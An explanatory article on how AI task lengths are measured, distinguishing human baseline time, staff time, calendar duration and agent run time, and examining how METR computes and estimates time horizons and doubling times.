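# Human baseline time, real work duration and agent run time: what an AI task length in hours or days measures

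## The four quantities that a task length can mean

People have commonly described what AI systems can do in hours since March 2025, when METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published a chart of the length of software tasks that the best AI models could complete. Statements such as "AI can do 16-hour tasks" or "agents will do multi-day work by 2027" mostly extend that chart or use its terms. The time in such a statement can mean any of four quantities, which can differ by a factor of ten or more for the same job.

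A hypothetical job shows how much the four quantities can differ. The owner of a small web shop wants its billing program to handle refunds in a second currency. The figures below are also hypothetical.

| Quantity | What the clock covers | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline time | A hired programmer who has never seen the code, from reading the instructions to a working change | 16 hours |
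| Staff time | The programmer who maintains the billing program, making the same change | 3 hours |
| Calendar duration | The piece of work, from the owner's request to the owner's acceptance | 9 days (216 hours) |
| Agent run time | An AI agent, from the start command to its final answer | 2 hours |

All four figures are correct for the same job. A newspaper could accurately report that an AI had done a 16-hour job, a three-hour job or a nine-day job, or that it had worked for two hours.

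Baseline time is the time that the makers of a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems) assign to a task. They pay skilled people who are new to the task, called baseliners, to do it while being timed, and they estimate the time if they have no usable attempt. In the invented job, the contractor spends much of the first day reading unfamiliar code. The maintainer skips that reading because she has context, meaning that she knows the code, its history and the people who use it. Her three hours are staff time, the working hours needed by someone who already knows the project. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that contractors were several times slower than maintainers on METR's own code.

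Calendar duration runs from the start of a piece of work to its acceptance, including nights, waiting and other duties. The nine days in the table include three hours of the maintainer's work. The request arrives on a Monday, she has other things to finish until Friday, a colleague looks at the change after the weekend, and the owner tries it out on the Wednesday. Agent run time is the elapsed time the agent spends working, however long the task would take a human. It depends heavily on the computers that serve the model and on the agent's set-up. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives this as the reason for not publishing exact run times, but adds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete.

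Baseline time and staff time are both measured in labour hours, the hours of human work summed over everyone who does it. The other two quantities are elapsed time. If two programmers work together for three hours, they spend six labour hours, but only three hours elapse.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an outside organization, founded in 2023, that tests the large AI companies' models. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, it has about 30 staff, is funded mainly by philanthropy, and accepts free computing credits but no cash from the companies.

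The systems it tests are AI agents. Each consists of a language model and a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools (such as running commands and editing files) and passes each result back to it until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit. An agent's time horizon is the baseline time of the tasks it is expected to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

METR starts from a suite of tasks. The 2025 paper used 170, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In one of the shortest, the agent identifies which of four file names is a shell script, which takes a person 3 seconds. In one eight-hour task, the agent writes custom code for a graphics chip to speed up a program that replays stock trades. Each task has a baseline time t, usually the geometric mean of the times of successful human attempts. A task has to be a coherent unit that can't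 be trivially split up, so METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Filan asked Rein, a METR researcher, why human time should stand for difficulty. Multiplying two numbers and solving a simple differential equation take about equally long for people who can do them, yet the equation seems harder. Rein answered that METR wants to factor out expertise. Models already solve olympiad problems that very few people can solve but fail at ordinary errands, and he thinks the time competent people take is closer to the number of actions a task requires. He called this speculative and conceded that one of the long tasks, finding a collision in a modified hash function, depends more on expertise than on the number of actions.

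The agent then attempts every task several times (about eight in the 2025 paper, six in METR's later procedure), and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. To these results METR fits a logistic curve, which gives the probability of success on a task of baseline time t:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b · log₂ t)))

The fit supplies two numbers for each agent. A higher a means more success at every length. The slope b says how fast success falls off, since each doubling of t lowers the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), by b. At p = 0.5 the log-odds are zero, so a = b · log₂ t, and the 50% horizon is 2^(a/b). For any other success rate q, set the log-odds to ln(q/(1 − q)) and solve for t:

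t_q = 2^((a − ln(q/(1 − q))) / b)

For q = 0.8, the logarithm is ln 4, about 1.386. The 80% horizon is therefore the 50% horizon divided by 2^(1.386/b), so their ratio depends only on the slope, b.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, can serve as the worked example. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's first figures for it as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. The ratio is 137/25, or about 5.5, which is within the range of four to six that Kwa and colleagues reported for earlier models. Solving for the curve's parameters, with t in minutes, gives b = 1.386 / log₂(5.48) ≈ 0.565 and a = 0.565 × log₂(137) ≈ 4.01. With these values, the curve gives success rates of about 66% on one-hour tasks, 26% on eight-hour tasks and 17% on 16-hour tasks.

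On this curve, a model with a horizon of just over two hours would finish about one 16-hour task in six, so a report that a model completed some 16-hour tasks does not establish a 16-hour horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that o3, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 110 minutes, succeeded at several tasks of over four hours. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success on any one of them can be much higher or lower. METR reports that on tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

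The 80% figure is less reliable than the 50% one. A later METR note by one of the 2025 paper's main authors called it something of an afterthought. The fitted curve has only two parameters, so its top and bottom cannot be fitted separately, and a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model improves on very long tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 26 models on 228 tasks with a flexible curve in place of the straight line in log₂ t. They found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes lies in that flat stretch, where a small change in the success rate changes the horizon a lot. They also confirmed an earlier METR result that one slope shared by all models predicts unseen data better than separate slopes. If all models do share one slope, every model's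 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, and quoting both adds no information about the model.

Horizons at higher success rates are even harder to measure. The GPT-5 curve would put the 99% horizon at about 29 seconds, but METR does not publish such values. The same note estimates that a real measurement would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each length band.

A horizon also depends on the task suite used to measure it. In January 2026 METR moved from its first suite, TH1, to a larger one, TH1.1, and re-estimated 14 models on it (METR, 2026). Most of the new values fell inside the old confidence intervals. The three-hour figure for GPT-5 in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) comes from the later suite's chart. Confidence intervals are wide when a suite has too few tasks that are hard enough for the model. For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic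 model from February 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. The new chart adds tasks with far longer estimated human times and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

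### Difficulty in hours

METR explains on its own page that "time horizon" measures the difficulty of a task, not the time an AI spends on it. It also rejects the most common misunderstanding, that the horizon is the length of time current agents can act autonomously. The author's note for METR describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that the AI can replace at a 50% success rate.

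People keep mistaking an agent's time horizon for its running time because both are measured in hours. Difficulty has no unit of its own, so METR used the time people took to do the tasks. "An agent with a 16-hour horizon" therefore sounds like "a battery with a 16-hour life", which does run for 16 hours. If METR had priced its tasks at, say, $100 per contractor hour, a $1,600 horizon would refer to the same tasks, and nobody would mistake it for a running time.

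It is easy to find publications that confuse the time a task takes a human with the time an AI agent works. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, says METR's chart shows how long AI "can stay on task" and expects the hour to become a day and then a week. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* says METR tests "how long" systems can autonomously handle difficult tasks, although the same sentence also mentions the time that skilled humans need. A Russian news report, Vesti.ru's *Назван главный риск при поручении длинных задач ИИ-агентам*, opens by saying that agents are working autonomously for longer, then converts METR's 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, into two eight-hour working days. That conversion is correct for a contractor's labour, but METR's data provide no basis for applying it to the agent's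 own working time.

Task lengths given in days are even more confusing, because an elapsed day is three times as long as a working day. In what follows, a working day is 8 labour hours, an elapsed day is 24 hours, and a working month is 167 labour hours, or about 21 working days. Kwa and colleagues chose the 167-hour figure for their forecast of "one-month" AI because people cannot work around the clock. "Two days" can therefore mean 16 hours of labour or 48 hours of agent run time. An agent left running for a week runs for 168 hours, almost exactly the number of labour hours in METR's working month, so "167 hours" could mean a month of human work or a week of run time unless the writer specifies which.

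### Why "unsupervised" is a separate claim

None of the four quantities measures supervision. In METR's tests, the agent works without human help on every task, even the three-second ones, so a longer horizon means harder tasks under the same condition.

Outside a benchmark, a task length doesn't show whether the agent worked unsupervised or whether its result was correct. Suppose the agent in the web shop runs for two hours, and the maintainer stops it twice to correct its handling of exchange rates. The run time is still two hours and the baseline time is still 16, but the work was supervised, with two interventions (an intervention is a human correction or instruction given after the agent has started). If nobody intervenes and the agent rounds every refund wrongly, the run is unsupervised but the result is worthless. Someone who claims unsupervised work therefore has to give the number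 of interventions and say who checked the result, as well as the length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports the length of the tasks separately from how the agents did them. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed on their own an estimated 46% of one class of research tasks, those estimated to need two to four hours of human work.

A horizon also does not show which work people can safely hand to an AI. The author's note for METR points out that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because errors do serious harm or are hard to spot. According to the note, there is also no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project entirely alone or only with the feedback a manager would normally give, because METR's suite at the time had no tasks in which an agent exchanges messages with a person.

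## How to check where a human baseline time came from

Every time horizon depends on a list of tasks and a baseline time for each. METR measures some of these times and estimates the rest. Most of the long tasks have only estimates, and any multi-day claim depends on those tasks. A published horizon doesn't show which times were measured and which were estimated.

### Who does the task and under what conditions

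Kwa and colleagues took their tasks from three sets. HCAST supplied 97 software tasks of one minute to 30 hours, RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research tasks of eight hours each, and SWAA supplied 66 single steps of software work that take a person up to 30 seconds. The baseliners were professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended a university in the world's top 100. They made just over 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours.

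In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the baseliners are a very small and biased sample of METR's own peers. If he is right and the bias makes them unusually fast, each task would take an average programmer longer than its rating, and every horizon would be too short as a measure of an average programmer's work. The horizons would still be valid as a measure of the baseliners' own work. A figure like "sixteen hours" therefore needs to be stated with the population it describes, in this case well-educated specialists who have never seen the project and are slower than its maintainers would be.

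According to Nguyen and Fithian, people and models get the same written instructions for each task, the same field for the answer and the same scoring function, which decides whether the answer passes. On HCAST tasks, the baseliner aims for a target score, and a model has to reach the same score to succeed.

Pay also affects the recorded time. Baseliners paid by the hour have no reason to hurry unless they get a bonus for speed, and those paid a flat fee per finished task have reason to abandon one that is going badly. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* reports that METR itself considers its baseliners to have had poor incentives to complete the long tasks. Tools matter too, because if baseliners may use an AI assistant, the recorded time is for a person working with a model. A benchmark's documentation should therefore state whether they could.

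For the seven RE-Bench tasks, METR fixes the time at eight hours and measures what people achieve in it, instead of measuring how long they take. The pass mark is the average score of human attempts that lasted between seven and nine hours. The task length is therefore exact by definition, and the uncertainty is in the pass mark.

### From several attempts to one time

About four people typically attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the n-th root of the product of n times:

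t = (t₁ · t₂ · … · tₙ)^(1/n)

In an invented example, four baseliners attempt a task. Three succeed, after 2, 5 and 12.5 hours, and the fourth gives up after 8 hours. METR's rule gives 5 hours, the cube root of 125 (2 × 5 × 12.5), but other reasonable rules give different answers.

| Rule | Baseline time | Difference from METR's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the successes | 5.0 hours | none |
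| Arithmetic mean of the successes | 6.5 hours | +30% |
| Geometric mean, with the failure entered as 8 hours | 5.6 hours | +12% |
| Geometric mean, with the failure as a lower bound of 8 hours | 6.5 hours | +31% |

The third rule treats the person who gave up as if she had finished at that moment, which is the shortest time the evidence allows. The fourth rule uses only the fact that she needed more than 8 hours, so it requires an assumption about how people's times vary. If times on a task follow a lognormal distribution (their logarithms follow a bell curve) with a standard deviation of a factor of 2.3, the central value that makes all four observations most likely is 6.5 hours. Under that assumption, people who need more than 8 hours typically need about 14.5, and the geometric mean of 2, 5, 12.5 and 14.5 is also 6.5.

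A good reason to prefer the geometric mean for measuring difficulty is that some people take several times as long as others, and one very slow baseliner can dominate an arithmetic mean. If the third person had needed 25 hours, the arithmetic mean would have risen from 6.5 to 10.7 hours, but the geometric mean only from 5 to 6.3. The geometric mean also suits METR's curve, which uses the logarithm of time. The arithmetic mean is better for budgeting labour, because the wage bill depends on total hours. With three successes and the 2.3-fold spread assumed above, the arithmetic mean is on average about 26% higher than the geometric mean.

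These choices affect the horizons proportionally. The success curve depends only on the ratio of a task's baseline time to the model's horizon, so if every baseline time rises by 30%, every horizon does too. In November 2026, ErnestScribbler reran METR's analysis in the LessWrong forum post *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, including the uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exactly known. Taking the failed human attempts into account raised horizons by 28–47%, which would increase Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 15 to 18. METR's practice of dropping failures therefore makes models look somewhat less capable, provided that the people who failed would have finished with more time.

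### The baseliners' own success rate

People often fail the longer tasks, which leaves fewer attempts to base a time on. Kwa and colleagues counted 286 successes in 558 attempts (51%) on the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and 236 in 249 on the SWAA tasks, which take seconds. If four people try a longer task and two fail, its baseline time depends only on the two who succeeded.

One could score the baseliners as models are scored, by counting each attempt as a pass or a fail and finding the task length at which they pass half the time. The SWAA tasks took almost none of the 2,529 hours, so the 558 other attempts lasted about 4.5 hours on average, and about half of them failed. The baseliners' own 50% horizon would therefore probably be a few hours at most. On that measure, Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon already exceeds that of the professionals whose times set the scale.

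METR downplays this comparison because the baseliners' incentives were poor. A baseliner who abandons a long task after an afternoon may have been able to finish it, whereas an employee with the same task would normally have to come back the next morning. In that case, the baseliner's failure reflects the contract more than her ability, and a horizon calculated from such failures is too low.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that human success rates, though flawed, are still a better yardstick than a fixed 50% or 80%, because a fixed rate requires the same reliability from models as tasks grow longer, whether or not people achieve it. Comparing models with the human rates suggests human-level horizons in roughly 2026–2027, with substantial uncertainty. Whether this comparison is fair depends on why the baseliners failed. It is fair if they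 mostly couldn't do the work, but it favours the models if people mostly stopped because finishing wasn't worth it to them, since models don't stop for that reason. Benchmark designers could help settle this by recording why each attempt failed and paying people enough to persist.

### Timed tasks and estimated tasks

In the first suite, TH1, 21 of the HCAST tasks had only a researcher's estimate. The larger suite of January 2026, TH1.1, relies on estimates much more. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of its 228 tasks use an expert's estimate because METR either had no usable measurement or judged the measurement invalid, for example when too few people succeeded.

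Estimated times are most common among the longest tasks. METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but the number with measured human times fell from six to five. The other 26 (84%) have estimated times, compared with about one in five of the shorter tasks. An early model with a four-minute horizon gets its score mainly from tasks that people were timed doing, while for a model with a 12-hour horizon, the tasks near the 50% point are mostly ones that somebody estimated would take about that long.

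Such judgements can be clearly wrong. A programmer who wrote one of the HCAST tasks reports in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* that METR's dataset gives 18 hours for the easy version of the task and 10 hours for the hard version, so at least one of those figures must be wrong. METR also revised the human time of 26 existing tasks when it moved to TH1.1.

A confidence interval doesn't reveal this kind of error. METR calculates its intervals by randomly resampling the task families, tasks and model runs many times, but it keeps each task's assigned time fixed. For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, the estimate was 289 minutes with an upper limit of 1,268 on TH1, and 320 minutes with an upper limit of 729 on TH1.1. The interval narrowed because the suite had more long tasks, although METR had measured human times for fewer of them.

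ErnestScribbler found that the intervals widen by only 14% when they include the uncertainty in the human times. That figure covers errors that differ from task to task and so partly cancel. If 31 long tasks each had an independent error of a factor of 2.3, the error in their average would be only about 16%. An error that all the tasks share doesn't cancel. METR might make such an error by hiring baseliners who are all unusually fast, or by having estimators who are all too pessimistic. If the shared error were as large as the spread between people on the same task, which is about 2.3-fold, it would move every horizon up or down by that factor, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from 5 to 28 hours.

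The table compares the horizons that METR published in January 2026 for five models on both suites.

| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

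The models had not changed. METR attributes most of the difference to the new task mix and random variation between runs, and a smaller part to the new software it uses to run the tests. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) reported in March that the values had changed again, because correcting a mistake in the curve fitting cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less. METR also warns there that results depend more and more on such modelling choices as models come to solve nearly everything in the suite. Lee quotes Rein, the METR researcher, as writing of the figure for Claude Opus 4.6, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

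### Tasks of a week or more

METR released its next suite, TH2, with the update of 20 November 2026. The headline figures have circulated mainly second-hand. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is 40 labour hours, but the longest tasks in TH1.1 take about 30. The new figure must therefore depend on the tasks with longer estimated times that METR added, or on extending the curve beyond its data.

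For anyone who wants to cite the week-long figure, the place to start is therefore the first appendix of the update by Kinniment and colleagues, "Difficulty Estimation and Baselining". The number to look for is the TH2 counterpart of "5 of 31", which is how many of the tasks near 40 hours a person has completed while being timed.

The week also applies only to some kinds of work. Newsroom America reports that the models did worse on the update's research tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

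The doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) can't be compared with earlier ones without knowing its start date and task suite. It suggests acceleration when compared with METR's older figure of seven months, or with the four months that Newsroom America gives for the original chart, but a slowdown when compared with METR's January figure of 89 days for TH1.1, counted from 2024. Neither comparison is reliable, because the task suites differ and the periods may differ as well.

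Four attempts at a 40-hour task take 160 hours of skilled labour and may all fail. Researchers have found substitutes that take less labour. METR used one for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR measured the human work behind this progress by interviewing two of the most active contributors and having Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% of extra speed.

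Claude Opus 4.8, one of the AI models that METR then tested, achieved a gain of about 1.5%. Someone could report that as "24 hours of human work", or three working days, even though no one had timed any of that work and METR stresses that the estimate is very uncertain. The contributors also said that they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. An estimator who looks only at the finished improvement can easily miss those hours, which timing the contributors would have included.

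Human times can also be inferred from the performance of AI models, as in *BRIDGE* (2026). The method first gives each task a difficulty score based on which models solve it. On METR's tasks, which have human times, it fits a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of time, and the line accounts for 81% of the variation. It then uses the line to estimate times for tasks in four other benchmarks that lack exact ones. This is convenient but circular when the question is what models can do, since a task might get 20 hours because it is about as hard for models as other tasks rated at 20 hours.

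Asking a model directly for a time estimate worked less well. Predictions from Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 fell in too narrow a range and separated the longer tasks poorly. This is a reason to give little weight to the agreement between Claude Opus 4.6 and the two speedrun contributors, at least until someone checks model estimates against timed work of that length.

### Equal steps in time and unequal steps in difficulty

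Even a perfectly measured baseline time may be a poor guide to difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty stays roughly flat between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Outside that range, it rises almost linearly with the logarithm of time. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold.

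To test their fit, they divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results on each group using curves fitted to the other four. Their flexible curve was more accurate than METR's straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from GPT-4-era models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the new estimates for some of these models fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the two curves almost coincide.

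So the flat stretch hardly affects today's horizons, but a similar one could distort multi-day claims. Nobody designed the suite to have a flat region, and METR's straight-line fit hid it. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why tasks beyond 30 hours should follow the same line, and the curve there may again be unusually flat or steep. If 40-hour tasks were no harder for AI than 20-hour tasks, a model could double its horizon with very little improvement, while if they were much harder, real progress would hardly show in the horizon.

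The two statisticians also calculated an ability score for each model without using human times. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than the statisticians' own corrected horizons did. METR's chart thus seems to be a good record of the models' relative ability on these tasks, but its labels in hours are less reliable.

The human-time label is weaker still outside software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, with less granular and often less robust data. METR found little correlation between human time and AI success for video understanding, so a horizon in hours has little meaning there, even if the human times were measured carefully.

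### Why the doubling time is firmer than the horizon

An error in baseline times can make a horizon wrong by a factor of two without changing the doubling time. If every baseline time is k times too long, every horizon is also k times too long. On METR's logarithmic chart, the line of models then moves up by log₂ k, but its slope, which gives the doubling time, stays the same.

Tasks that are easier for AI than their human times suggest have a similar effect. All models score too well on them, so their errors go in the same direction. Kwa and colleagues say this is why they trust the slope more than any single model's horizon. ErnestScribbler's results are consistent with this, since doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

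The slope does change if the error grows or shrinks with the length of the task. Suppose the baseline times are right for one-minute tasks but half the true value for 16-hour tasks, with the error growing smoothly in between. From one minute to 16 hours is 9.9 doublings, but the chart would show only 8.9. If the reported doubling time were 4 months, the true one would be 3.6 months.

ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger baseliners, a bias that can't be ruled out from the public data. If so, the times for long tasks are too short compared with those for easy ones, and the true horizons are growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this. If the estimated times for long tasks are too high, they would have the opposite effect and make growth look too fast.

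SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults from public software projects, may contain a distortion of this kind. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to it, time horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models of the same period. They suggest the difference may come from the benchmark's time ratings, which are annotators' estimates of how long an engineer familiar with the project would need. These estimates may understate how long a contractor would take, mostly on the easier tasks. That would widen the gap in rated time between easy and hard tasks and make progress look faster.

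Errors in estimated task times distort the measured growth rate most over short periods. Suppose the best horizon rises from 1 hour to 16 hours in 16 months, which is four doublings at 4 months each. If the times for the one-hour tasks are accurate but the estimates for the 16-hour tasks are twice the true value, the horizon really rose to 8 hours, which is three doublings at 5.3 months each. If the estimates are half the true value, there were five doublings at 3.2 months each. The same twofold error over the whole period since 2019 would change the doubling time far less. Most forecasts of multi-day horizons extend recent growth, which is measured on the longest tasks, where METR has the fewest timed tasks.

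Replacing tasks can also shift the slope more than retiming them does. For the period since 2019, METR got a doubling time of 196 days with either suite (the three oldest models kept their TH1 values). For models since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days on TH1 to 131 on TH1.1, and for models since 2024 it fell from 109 to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. A doubling time quoted without its suite and start year could therefore be any of these values.

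### Checklist for a baseline time

1. Find out how many tasks near the claimed length people completed against the clock. If the source gives no number, treat the hours as an estimate.
2. Compare the claimed length with the longest task in the suite. Above that length, the figure comes from the fitted curve alone. (On TH1.1, METR already considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable.)
3. Note who the baseliners were, whether they knew the project, what their pay rewarded and whether they could use AI tools.
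4. Look for the number of failed attempts and what became of them. If only successes count, the typical time is probably longer than the rating.
5. Where the time is an estimate, ask who made it. An engineer who has done similar work is a better source than a language model, and hours inferred from AI performance can't serve as evidence of AI performance.
6. Allow for an error of about 2.3 times in either direction on the absolute figure, even if the published interval is narrower.
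7. With a doubling time, write down the task suite and the start year, and compare it only with figures that share both.

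## How to adjust a baseline time for people who know the project

A baseline time measures how long a task takes someone new to the project, but companies mostly want to know how much work an AI would save their own staff. Converting one into the other requires knowing how much slower a newcomer is than staff. The usual estimate, 5 to 18 times, comes from four small jobs at METR and probably overstates the gap on tasks that last for days.

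### Five issues from METR's own code

An issue is an entry on a software project's to-do list, such as a bug report or feature request. Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues from an internal METR repository (a store of a project's code and its history). METR's staff had fixed them during their normal work. One issue contained two unrelated jobs, so the researchers split it, making six tasks.

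Outside contractors and AI agents then attempted the same work, and the repository's maintainers scored the solutions as they would a colleague's. A solution got 1 if they would accept it unchanged, 0.75 if they would accept it despite small flaws, 0.25 if it first needed minor changes, and 0 if it needed fundamental rework.

| Task | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's mark | Ratio | Difference |
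|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 1 | 16 | 76 min |
| Issue 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | 6 | 93 min |
| Issue 9, first part | 235 min | none | none | | |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min (on a slight variant) | 1 | 14 | 64 min |
| Issue 10 | 20 min | none | none | | |
| Issue 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 19 | 88 min |

The "5- to 18-fold" gap comes from these four ratios. The agents of the time did badly on most of the tasks. Kwa and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet between 5 and 12 times on each task. Every agent scored zero on issue 8, issue 10 and the long part of issue 9. On issue 1, average scores ranged from 0.35 for GPT-4o to 0.88 for o1. On the short part of issue 9, Claude got full marks every time and GPT-4o got none.

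Issue 11 asked for simple comments in ten files. A maintainer wrote them in five minutes and a contractor took 93, but the agents failed in all of their roughly 30 attempts. With a horizon of 39 minutes, o1 should usually succeed at a five-minute task, but its failure is much less surprising if the task is rated at 93 minutes. Kwa and colleagues concluded that time horizons may correspond better to a newcomer's labour than to a maintainer's.

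The experiment shows that the gap between contractors' and maintainers' times can be very large on small jobs, but not how large it usually is. Each ratio compares one contractor with one maintainer, and the maintainers' times look rounded. If the "5 minutes" for issue 1 was really 7, the ratio falls from 16 to under 12. The only task that took a maintainer half a day has no contractor time, so there is no data on the gap for tasks that take staff longer than 20 minutes.

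All the issues also come from a single repository. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) concludes that comparisons of agents' results across repositories have to account for the repository itself. METR's project was small and private, and its authors were still available to fix it, so results from it may be unusually high or low.

### Context and skill

A maintainer is faster on her own project even if she lacks the general skill that would make her faster on any project. Kwa and colleagues point out that she can guess the cause of a bug from earlier bugs, and that she knows whether her organisation would want a quick patch or a thorough repair.

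The ratios in the table reflect general skill as well as knowledge of the project. Some contractors asked "what is DVC?" (a general tool for managing data) or "what is bootstrapping again?" (a standard statistical method). An engineer who had used both elsewhere would have saved the time spent on these questions, even without having seen METR's code. METR also selects its staff, who may be faster than the contractors on any project. METR (2026) says that top engineers, such as employees of AI companies, would be faster than its baseliners.

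Across the benchmark, the baseliners' lack of context lengthens the recorded times, but their above-average skill probably shortens them.

A crossover experiment could separate the two. Maintainers of two projects would each fix issues in both, so the same people would work with and without context. If the issues were equally hard, the difference between their times on their own project and on the other one would be due to context.

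The gap also depends on the activity. Contractors took 8 minutes on average to mark a solution and maintainers took 3.5, a ratio of only 2.3. But the contractors' marks were less consistent, with correlations of 50–60% compared with 88–91% for maintainers. A company that hires newcomers to check an agent's work therefore gets slower and less accurate checks.

### A constant multiplier or an onboarding cost

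There are two simple models of the gap. In the first, lack of context slows every step of the work equally:

baseline time = k × staff time

In the second, the newcomer first learns the project and then works as fast as a maintainer:

baseline time = onboarding + staff time

Suppose that k is 10 and onboarding takes 9 hours.

| Staff time | Constant multiplier | Onboarding cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10 × 1 = 10 hours | 9 + 1 = 10 hours |
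| 40 hours | 10 × 40 = 400 hours | 9 + 40 = 49 hours |

Measurements on one-hour tasks could not distinguish between these models. For a week of staff work, however, the first model gives ten working weeks and the second gives slightly more than one.

The models differ in whether what a newcomer learns in the first hour still helps in the tenth. Suppose the 40 hours of staff work are 40 one-hour issues. If the company hires a new contractor for each issue, it pays for 10 hours 40 times, or 400 hours. If one contractor handles all of them, it pays for the 9 hours of onboarding only once, and the total is 49 hours.

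A difference in skill multiplies the working time in either case. If the contractor also takes 1.5 times as long as the maintainer after onboarding, the 40-hour job takes 9 + 60 = 69 hours. As jobs get longer, the ratio of the contractor's time to the maintainer's then falls towards 1.5 instead of 1.

METR's four pairs of times fit the onboarding model better. The ratio of contractor to maintainer time varies threefold, but the difference only ranges from 64 to 93 minutes. Adding 80 minutes for onboarding to the maintainer's time predicts every contractor's time to within 25%. Multiplying by 16, which suits the five-minute issues, predicts 320 minutes for issue 8, but the contractor spent 113. That contractor's solution needed changes, though the maintainers considered them minor. The evidence is weak because it depends on the one issue that took a maintainer more than five minutes.

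Kwa and colleagues also timed contractors on six tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Four were rated "under 15 minutes", for which the researchers assumed a typical time of about 4 minutes. The contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, with a geometric mean of 33. For the two tasks rated at one to four hours, the assumed time was 120 minutes and the contractors averaged 132. They therefore took about eight times the assumed time on the shorter tasks, but only 10% longer than assumed on the longer ones. This isn't a direct comparison with maintainers, because the ratings assume someone who has spent only a few hours with the code, but it also suggests that the multiplier falls as tasks get longer.

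Some of the fixed overhead in a baseline time is unrelated to the project. METR's researchers watched recordings of 50 attempts at benchmark tasks and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, baseliners spent 25% to 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

The two models came up in an online exchange about how to interpret the horizons. One writer argued that METR's contractors were like new hires on their first day, so a 50-minute horizon should count as only 3 to 10 minutes for someone who knows the code. Combined with requiring 80% success, this adjustment delayed the projected date for month-long tasks by more than three years. Another writer objected that the 5- to 18-fold gap appears when people apply months of context to a job of perhaps 10 minutes or an hour. For a month-long task, this writer said, a newcomer would typically need two months, not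 5 to 18, though perhaps six in an especially tricky field.

The first writer agreed that the gap should shrink as tasks get longer, but still thought short horizons should be reduced substantially. The writer suggested that the tasks measured so far may have been too short for newcomers to benefit from what they learned while working. If so, the gap could be roughly a constant multiplier on short tasks and added onboarding time on longer ones.

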